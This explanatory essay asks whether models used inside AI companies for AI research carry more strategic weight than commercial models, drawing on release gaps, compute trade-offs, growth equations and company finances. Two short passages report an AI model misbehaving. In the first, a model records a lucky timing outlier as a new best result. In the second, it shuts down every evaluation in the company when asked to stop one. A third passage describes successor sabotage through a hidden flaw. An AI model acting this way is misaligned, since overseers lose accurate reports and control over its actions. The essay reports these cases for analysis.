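# Do models used for AI research have a different strategic importance from general commercial models?

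## What it means to use a model for AI research

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text, including computer code. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training it on data. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, and customers use them to answer questions, write software and do office work. These companies also use the models for AI research, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run. They often start using a model this way weeks or months before customers can buy access to it.

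The idea of a machine that helps build a better machine is much older than these products. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Good. According to the report, some observers see in what AI companies do now the beginnings of the process Good described, while others see ordinary tools, about as momentous as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

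### What the work consists of

Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The team has to design a small trial, collect and filter the data, write the training code, reserve the chips and keep the run from crashing. It then scores the result on tests that other people wrote, and has to guess whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. All of this depends on engineers who design chips and run the clusters, in which thousands of chips work as one machine.

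According to Toner and colleagues, most frontier AI companies split AI research between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor runs, look for efficiency gains and gather data. The workshop report also ranks the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Its contributors knew of standard tests for the first two categories but none for the last two.

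Models help most with lower-level research tasks. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer (a company that trains models among the most capable of the day) was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training later models, far more than he could have built by hand. Developers also use models to filter training data and grade answers, which once took human judgement. These are anecdotes, and the first covers only well-chosen tasks. Toner and colleagues themselves cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

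A year later the sessions had grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its published account of the models' abilities and safety tests, describes several sessions from its own staff's use. The company picked these sessions because an automated grader had scored them near the median for value. In one, a researcher who studies the internal workings of models brought the question of how to steer a model's behaviour in a new direction. Claude read the existing code, answered the researcher's conceptual questions, built the tooling, ran the experiment and reported graded results.

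Models are weaker at research judgement than at engineering. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 helped mostly by carrying out engineering, and much less with research judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example of poor judgement. Staff asked the model to speed up a piece of code. At the end of the job, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in search of a lucky timing. It logged an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes put the stable median near 7.58. Anthropic had a reason to look for failures, because it used the episode to support its finding that the model could not replace its researchers. Even so, recording a lucky timing as an improvement is bad science.

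### From pretraining to release

Mythos Preview is also a good model to follow from start to finish, because Anthropic dated the steps. Anthropic first pretrained it on text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Older models therefore contributed to it before any researcher used it. Pretraining, the largest training stage, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), turns the base model into something people can use. Along the way, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for testing, so for most of this period "the model" was several related sets of weights.

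The next step was internal deployment, which means making a model available only within the company that developed it. Anthropic used to give its staff a snapshot as soon as it looked ready in tests during training. The company was more careful with Mythos Preview because the model showed early signs of unusual ability. For 24 hours, only a small group could use it while specialists in security, interpretability (the study of a model's internals) and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) ran about a dozen checks. In one check, they replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff. The reviewers found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and Anthropic began using the first early version internally on February 24, 2026.

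Testing continued while staff worked with the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later, monitored use. For instance, when a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone in the company was running. During internal deployment, staff therefore get useful help from a model while they are still learning how it behaves.

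On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and opened it to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. A model's release gap is the time between its first internal use and its release to customers. Counting to April 7, the gap for Mythos Preview was 42 days. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues likewise write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the model was available internally for at least six weeks before the announcement.

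That gap could be shorter or longer, depending on which outside users are counted. Some outside pilot users had early versions before the announcement, which would shorten it. Most customers never got Mythos Preview and waited until June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a slightly stronger model with restrictions in several fields. By that measure, Anthropic's staff had a model of this class on February 24, 105 days before the general public did.

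Other cases do not establish a normal gap between having a model in house and releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and that public evidence on the subject is scarce. Six weeks is much shorter, but when models improve quickly, a short gap may mean as large a difference in ability as a long one used to.

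The length of a gap also doesn't show the reason for it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors. Toner and colleagues propose tracking the gap partly because a developer might hold back its best model for that reason. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An outsider could not have known from the 42 days alone whether the company was keeping the model to itself as a research tool.

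### Three uses for the same chips

Every stage of this runs on compute, the processing power of specialised chips over the hours they run. A developer uses it for training, experiments and serving. Training runs produce new models and can occupy a large cluster for a long time. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test whether an idea should be included in the next big one. Serving means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is paid for once, while serving costs money with every query. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million to train GPT-4, compared with a few cents for each query afterwards.

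These uses compete because a chip that is busy with one of them cannot do another. A developer can order more chips, but they cost money and take time to arrive, so its computing capacity is fixed in the short term. Giving more of that capacity to customers makes researchers wait, and giving more to a training run leaves less for testing the run's design. The competition has limits, since revenue from customers helps to pay for the next cluster.

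Research use means running a model to do AI research, as opposed to selling it or offering it for other work. It takes up a company's chips in two ways. The model needs chips to write code for staff, and those chips could otherwise serve paying customers. The experiments it writes also need chips. If a model can prepare ten experiments in an afternoon and the cluster has room for two, the other eight wait. Toner and colleagues list compute among the things that might hold back the automation of AI research, and they count allocating it as one of a research scientist's tasks. They also want to know how much compute companies use for experiments designed by people and how much for experiments designed by AI. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose, which is patchy.

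### A distinct model, a distinct capability or a distinct use

People can mean quite different things by "models used for AI research", even though the phrase sounds like the name of a kind of model. This is true both of people who worry about such models and of people who dismiss the worry.

A "model used for AI research" may mean a separate model whose weights are never used to serve customers. AI Frontiers reported that Google's engineers have had one called "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Helpful-only versions are another example, though developers make those mainly for testing. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was a general model, and the Anthropic staff who used it for research were using the same line of snapshots that later went to partners.

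They may instead mean a separate skill that matters for AI research and does not come with being good at everything else. Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview could greatly speed up research by being extraordinarily good at a few core tasks, even if it could not stand in for senior researchers. The company thought this unlikely, given how much talent and compute already go into those tasks, and expected that its staff would notice such a skill if it appeared. Participants in Toner's workshop disagreed about whether a system able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Some took this as obvious, while others expected the system to need costly new data for each new field.

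The remaining possibility is that AI research is a separate use of an ordinary model with ordinary skills, and only the work and the setting differ. Stix and colleagues describe internal deployment largely in these terms. Inside the company, a model may run with different safeguards, and its users have access that outsiders lack. They can apply it to especially valuable work, such as building its successor, and it may have permission to change the company's code. In one session that Anthropic published, the model wrote and ran code for an experiment on steering, and in another it wrote and tested code for a new option in a commercial programming tool. Anthropic classified the first as research and the second as pure engineering, but an observer might not have seen much difference between them.

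Claims that AI research involves a separate model, a separate capability or a separate use each need a different kind of evidence. An inventory of a company's weights would reveal a separate model, and tests could in principle find a separate capability. Only someone who can see what the company does with the model can identify a separate use.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 is sold to everyone with additional classifiers. These programs flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities), and the development of frontier language models. Anthropic changed how the limit on frontier language model development worked within two days of publishing it. When a classifier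 flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable 5. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have arranged for a fallback model.

A customer who asks Fable 5 for help with a pretraining pipeline may get an answer from Opus, while Anthropic's own researchers have run experiments with the stronger weights. A company can therefore treat research use differently without building a different model. This example doesn't show whether the underlying capability is special. A classifier sorts requests by subject, and it would do so even if answering them took the same skill as fixing bugs in a shopping site.

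### What "strategic importance" means here

A model is strategically important to the extent that it affects who leads in AI, how fast the field moves, and who can oversee it. Sales alone do not make a model strategically important, though the revenue may well help a developer gain a lead.

All these effects appear in the arguments about research use. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading companies are best placed to extend their lead. Toner and colleagues are more concerned with pace and oversight. Faster research would give people less time to notice and respond to dangerous abilities, and if AI systems did most of the research, people would understand less about how the results came about. A wider gap between internal and public models would also make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

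These effects can occur separately. If every leading developer had an equally good research assistant, the field would speed up, but the ranking of developers might not change. If a single company kept a strong model secret and got only modest help from it, the ranking might also stay the same, but nobody outside the company could check what the model was doing.

There are three main views on whether research use gives a model special strategic importance. One is that research capability is decisive, because a developer that builds its next model sooner can use it to build the one after that sooner still. Another is that general commercial strength matters at least as much, because customers provide the money and practical experience needed to develop future models. The third is that the difference lies in how a model is used, because the same weights can serve customers and help train their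 successor on the same day.

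## The view that research capability is the decisive asset

People who hold that research capability is decisive think a model that can do AI research differs from a product like a word processor because it can help its makers build a better researcher. They value it less for what customers would pay this year than for how much sooner it would bring the next model and the one after that. In a 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

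*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, gives the most detailed version of this view. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research because automating more of its own work lets it move faster. With Agent-1, its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace, and the company keeps it in house. By the autumn of 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, have sped up progress fiftyfold. Customers get smaller, cheaper models. The multipliers are guesses, and a scenario is not evidence that its events will happen. Still, it illustrates the view clearly, because OpenBrain gets ahead through what its models do for its own researchers, and sales are secondary.

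Eth and Davidson (2025) make the argument without the story in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney focus on how valuable such models would be to a thief or a saboteur. The more worried participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues described also hold this view. These sources are not independent of one another, since Acharya co-wrote the workshop report with Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and others.

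### How the loop works

The loop starts when a developer gives a new model to its researchers and they find improvements sooner than they would have without it. Many of these are software improvements, which here means anything that gets more out of the same chips, such as a better training method or cleaner data. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that Google DeepMind built on a language model, has already found some. According to Whitfill and Wu, its discoveries cut the training time of a large language model by 1 percent.

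A software gain can make the next model more capable for the same training cost and let the same chips run more copies of it. The developer then has a larger and more capable AI workforce for the next round of research, which should go faster. A one percent gain is far too small to start a self-sustaining acceleration. The argument requires each round to speed up the next even after the easy discoveries have been made, which depends on whether the gains are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

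Eth and Davidson narrow the question by assuming that hardware stays fixed. Chip factories take years to build, so it is reasonable to doubt that AI would speed up the supply of chips very soon, but new training methods don't require new factories. If software gains alone can sustain the loop of AI improving AI, a company could get further ahead of its rivals using the data centres it already has.

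### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation describe the contest between more research and harder discoveries with an equation:

g = k·R^λ·S^(−β)

S is software quality, roughly the amount of useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do. Its growth rate is g, R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.75, doubling the effort raises growth by about 68 percent. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, growth from the same effort falls by about 29 percent each time software quality doubles.

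Suppose first that people do all the research and their number stays the same. R is constant while S rises, so progress slows. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24. Most technologies behave roughly like this, and companies keep progress steady only by adding more and more researchers.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good yields twice as much research work, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

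The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which can then supply the next doubling of effort in less time.

Two cases show how much r affects the pace of progress. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ), or about 0.84, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.1 and the third about 8.5. If the values of λ and β are swapped, r falls to 0.67 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before. After the same 12-month first doubling, the second takes about 14.3 months and the third about 17. Five doublings, which make software 32 times as good, take 44 months in the first case and 87 months in the second.

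In the first case, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within the first 75 months. With a real technology, some factor the equation leaves out would have to stop this acceleration long before then.

The same arithmetic shows why holders of this view expect leads to matter. If two developers follow identical paths 12 months apart, the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's when the leader completes its first doubling. With r at 1.5, it is about 3.6 times as good by month 44, although the follower is still 12 months behind. With r at 0.67, the leader's advantage shrinks to about 1.6 times over the same period. Both figures assume the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is rarely true in this industry.

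### Published estimates of r

No company has yet handed its research over to AI entirely, so nobody has measured r in the case the argument is about. Researchers instead estimate r from years when people did the work, dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio equals λ/β when growth is steady.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their estimates include an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Whitfill and Wu think the evidence allows for an r above 1, but call it imperfect and mixed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), also writing for Forethought, adopted a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4 the loop would die out quickly, and at 3.6 it would run faster than in any of the worked cases above.

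In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated r at almost exactly 1. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. But they also cite other estimates of algorithmic progress, including 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the frontier and tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. With the same figure for effort, the first would put r at about 0.8 and the second at about 2.1. The choice between published estimates can therefore determine whether the loop is expected to slow down or accelerate.

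Even a good historical estimate might not hold for long, because some parts of the work can improve only so far. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already gets half of what the chips can theoretically deliver, so it can improve by a factor of two at most. They expect AI to help more with some algorithms than with others, which could produce spurts of fast growth that stop when the less improved algorithms hold back the rest. By their rough calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

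None of this refutes the view, but the view depends on a number being on one particular side of 1, and it could easily be on the other.

### Why an equally valuable consumer product has no such loop

Suppose a developer earns a billion dollars a year from accountants who use its model to prepare tax returns, and its own staff use the same model to find training improvements that would otherwise have cost a billion dollars a year to find. An investor might value the two uses equally, but they have different effects in the growth equation. A finished tax return changes neither S nor R, while a better training method raises S, which adds to the research effort behind every later discovery.

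Cunningham and colleagues draw the difference in a diagram where ability at AI research leads back to better algorithms, while ability at other valuable work contributes only to the economy. On this picture, AI could rapidly get better at improving its own algorithms with little effect on the rest of the economy. They acknowledge that this separation is a strong simplification. Fast progress might well extend to any task whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, which customers also pay for.

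A model that prepares tax returns also contributes to better models indirectly, because its revenue buys the chips to train them. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in their fuller equations and expect it to be slower. The developer has to collect the money, then order and install the hardware. A rival without the customers may also be able to raise the same money from investors, but it can't buy a training method that the developer keeps secret. The claim is therefore only that commercial use lacks the direct loop, since customers still contribute through revenue.

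The difference should also affect what a thief would want to steal. AI Frontiers points out that an adversary who waits for a public release before stealing a model remains a follower. To reach the frontier, it has to steal internal models while they are new, and it would especially value one that could do research around the clock. Acharya and Delaney likewise describe internal systems as both a valuable asset and a prime target, and they add a danger that a tax product doesn't pose. In what they call successor sabotage, a model with a hidden flaw, planted or accidental, corrupts the models it helps to build. Defects could then compound along with improvements. Both works reason about incentives and possibilities, and neither reports a case in which someone gained a lead by stealing a research model.

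### The objection that experiments need compute

The calculation above assumed that research effort rises in step with software quality, which treats AI labour as the only input to research. But experiments also need chips, and if the stock of chips is fixed, a vast workforce of AI researchers might spend most of its time waiting for them.

How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers choose when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. For a bakery, σ is high between two brands of flour, because it can switch between them almost freely, and close to zero between flour and bakers, because it cannot replace flour with bakers. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

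For a sense of scale, let a developer start with one unit of labour and one unit of compute, give them equal weight, and then add labour while compute stays put. Research effort, which starts at 1, becomes:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

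In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, the effect on the loop depends on σ. When σ is above 1, progress still accelerates if r is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the weight counts, so in the faster of the two worked cases (λ = 0.75, β = 0.5), labour would need more than two-thirds of the weight for progress to accelerate. When σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and explosive growth requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

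To estimate σ, the two economists gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, and compared the compute each company used per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If companies move heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper, compute and labour are good substitutes. The first specification gave a σ of 2.58, which means that a company uses about 28 percent more compute per employee when wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity that high, compute would hardly restrain the loop.

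Whitfill and Wu's second specification addresses the worry that small experiments may not be enough. If a method has to be tested at close to the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing, then a given stock of chips can run fewer and fewer useful tests. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Computation got much cheaper over the decade, but the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still put a growing share of their money into compute, which suggests here that they can't do without it. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

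The same 27 observations thus support both a loop that compute barely slows and one that compute stops. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which specification is right. They note that the first rests on better data. But they also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when the data are limited to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated another way. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes, even if it isn't clearly different from 1.

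The second estimate has a more serious problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes it hard to learn how companies trade staff against experiments. They acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

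That 2026 paper suggests better ways to find out. A developer could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. For much less money, it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

One reply from defenders of the loop, which doesn't depend on such data, is that good researchers need fewer experiments because they pick better ones, design them more carefully and try ideas out at small scale first. If a team can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, it can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. This is sensible, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed skill at extrapolating leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged, because the thousandfold gain comes only once. The reply supports the loop only if AI researchers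 keep getting better at extrapolating.

Another reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This holds if useful experiments stay the same size. But if they have to grow with frontier models, the gain cancels out, because the same improvement increases the effective size of those models by just as much.

A third reply is that compute does set a ceiling, but the ceiling may be high. With equal weights, it is 2 times the original effort at σ = 0.5, 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. All three values make the inputs complements, and none allows an endless explosion. *AI 2027* assumes a limit of this kind, with its huge Agent-4 workforce achieving only a fiftyfold speed-up because experiments have to wait for chips. Of the three replies, this one matters most for the question of who leads in AI, because the eventual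 levelling off would matter little to a developer whose research ran sixteen times as fast for a year or two.

This view fails if σ is in fact close to zero. In that case chips are the decisive asset, because a better research model mostly helps whoever has spare chips to test the ideas it generates.

### Tasks that still need people

A shortage of human labour can limit research, as can a shortage of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity for the period when AI can do some research tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, capacity cannot exceed L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, describes how well one research task can make up for another.

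At σ = 0.5, AI that can do half of the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold. The limit is a hundredfold at 90 percent of the tasks and ten-thousandfold at 99 percent. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the limit at 90 percent is only tenfold. Computer scientists know this last case as Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a system helps less and less because the other parts limit the overall speed.

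Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop often talked past each other because they pictured this process differently. In the picture that alarms people, AI first makes research perhaps 20 percent more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, and each bottleneck falls soon after it appears. A second group could accept that automation keeps spreading and still expect progress to fizzle out, because each round yields too little to sustain the next. In the terms used above, the two pictures differ on whether r is above or below 1.

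Two other pictures concern the share α. Under Amdahl's law, α stops rising because people still have to think up new research programmes or operate the data centres, even though AI writes the code and runs the experiments. In what the workshop report calls the expanding pie, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research might then move very quickly while people remained central to it.

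Toner and colleagues doubt that a few more years of data will settle the matter, because each camp can explain away awkward evidence. For example, one side sees current models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while the other blames clumsy software tools and expects performance to jump once the tools improve. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who believe in fast progress see the feedback loop speeding up. Sceptics answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress through them only brings closer the point where progress stalls.

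A record of steady automation up to 90 percent of tasks is compatible with both camps' forecasts, because so much of the effect they disagree about would come from the last few tasks. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent raises the ceiling a hundredfold, the same factor as going from zero to 90 percent.

The worried camp's argument also depends on research ability turning into power outside the laboratory. Toner and colleagues trace the workshop's disagreement on this point to two technical questions. The first is how much data a system needs to learn a new task, known as sample efficiency. The second is whether progress in a field depends on serial experiments, where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. A system that learned from a few examples and could practise in simulation might move quickly from AI research to medicine or military planning.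 If it needed large datasets and slow physical trials, automated research would take longer to affect the world, and governments could use that time to respond.

Even so, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that it justified preparing now. They warn in their report of "strategic surprise", in which research accelerates enormously inside a company but outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems begin operating in the world. If that is right, the lack of a visible explosion is weak evidence against one. The argument is also convenient for believers, who can use company secrecy to excuse any lack of evidence for their view.

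## The view that general commercial models matter as much

People who think general commercial models matter as much as research models can accept that AI can speed up AI research. They argue that the skills, money and experience behind such research come from selling models for ordinary work. A developer's sales are easy to see from outside, unlike its internal research. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). The sale valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion when the shares began trading in November, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported.

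### One set of skills

The most direct argument for this view is that AI research and commercial work require much the same abilities. A researcher who hands work to a model needs it to write code, find bugs, follow a long plan and interpret results sensibly, and a bank's software team needs much the same. Both may use the same tool. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) explains that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex break a large project into tasks that a model can handle. AI developers sell these agents and also use them in their own work. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for coding, according to *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* (Head Topics). Commercial competition therefore pays for improvements in the skill that AI researchers use most, and a company that wins coding customers also gets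 a better model for its own research.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a broader version of this argument in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They looked at 14 tasks that a US survey of occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that someone could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others require laboratory equipment, coordination with colleagues or long projects. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and again much of the work needed physical presence or sustained independent action. They infer that by the time an AI system can do a researcher's whole job, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

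Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research, though, because most AI research happens on a computer and testing a training method doesn't require preparing tissue samples. AI research does also require long, independent projects, and office customers pay for the ability to carry those out too. But the inference is about automating the whole job. A system that did half of a researcher's tasks could speed up research a good deal while remaining far from able to replace anyone, in a laboratory or an ordinary office.

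Research and commerce also need different strengths from a model. A company that uses a model for its accounts wants very few mistakes, but a researcher can let a model try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works, so occasional brilliance may matter more than reliability in research. AI developers can also train models on years of their own code and experiment records. A model trained heavily on those records might become much better at AI research than its general ability would suggest, as OpenBrain's models do in *AI 2027*.

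Anthropic's publications about its Mythos models show little sign of this so far. But the models' weak research judgement is a problem for the commercial view. Customers pay a great deal for engineering, though few need a model that can judge which training experiment is worth running on a thousand chips. If judgement is what automated research lacks, commercial demand may not lead developers to improve it.

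### Customers as a source of compute

Even a developer with excellent research models needs money for the chips to run them. Dean Ball made the financial argument in June 2026, shortly after the US government began deciding, customer by customer, who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*). *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) describes Ball as the architect of President Trump's AI strategy.

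Ball, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), wrote that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, the model falls behind the frontier and margins shrink. Delaying a release shortens this period because rivals keep working. If they need six months to match a model from the day it is ready, a delay of 42 days, the length of Mythos Preview's release gap, removes nearly a quarter of the time in which its developer can charge frontier prices. Ball added that the companies building data centres are counting on a worldwide market, and that nobody spends $100 billion on a data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that a government might approve.

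Ball has an interest in this argument, since he was working at OpenAI by mid-July. But Anthropic's accounts fit it fairly well. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company wrote in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled in the spring of 2026, then grew by 45 percent over the summer, to $16.8 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. However, Ball's claim is about how quickly a single model stops earning money, and these company-wide totals don't show that.

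The prospectus gives better evidence on who pays for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2025 Anthropic kept 2 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That came to about $23 million, while the compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion, so investors were paying for practically all of it. In the first half of 2026, the company kept 66 cents of each dollar, or about $10.8 billion, and the same compute cost at least $5.9 billion. Revenue from customers now more than covered the research compute, although salaries and other costs still left an operating loss of $693 million.

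Anthropic has also used up surprisingly little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the prospectus. The difference is $9.4 billion, roughly what the company now spends on compute in a single quarter. (You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.)

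OpenAI's position is different. It is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and another $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In a July presentation to investors, OpenAI put its long-term compute bill at $856 billion and its cumulative cash burn at $278 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. A developer can evidently run frontier research for years on outside funding.

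This weakens the claim that research depends on current sales, but investors expect to be repaid, mostly from future sales. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its listing and the private placements alongside it, after its revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far lower sales, raised $7.5 billion in June at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. That would not cover one quarter of Anthropic's compute.

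Commercial strength also helps a developer get chips that others own. Tom's Hardware adds up Anthropic's named compute deals to roughly $800 billion over the coming decade, much of it under contracts that the company can't easily leave. One deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, is with SpaceXAI, which trains the competing Grok models. SpaceXAI has its own chips and research programme, but it will rent many Nvidia processors to a rival with more customers. The largest cloud suppliers have also quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

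Money alone has not been enough. It pays for experiments, but somebody still has to choose good ones. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies can spend what a cutting-edge model costs, and three of them have little to show for it. One of the three is Meta, which has an enormously profitable advertising business. Its AI work has apparently improved its ad targeting, but Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and changes of leadership for its failure to produce a leading general model.

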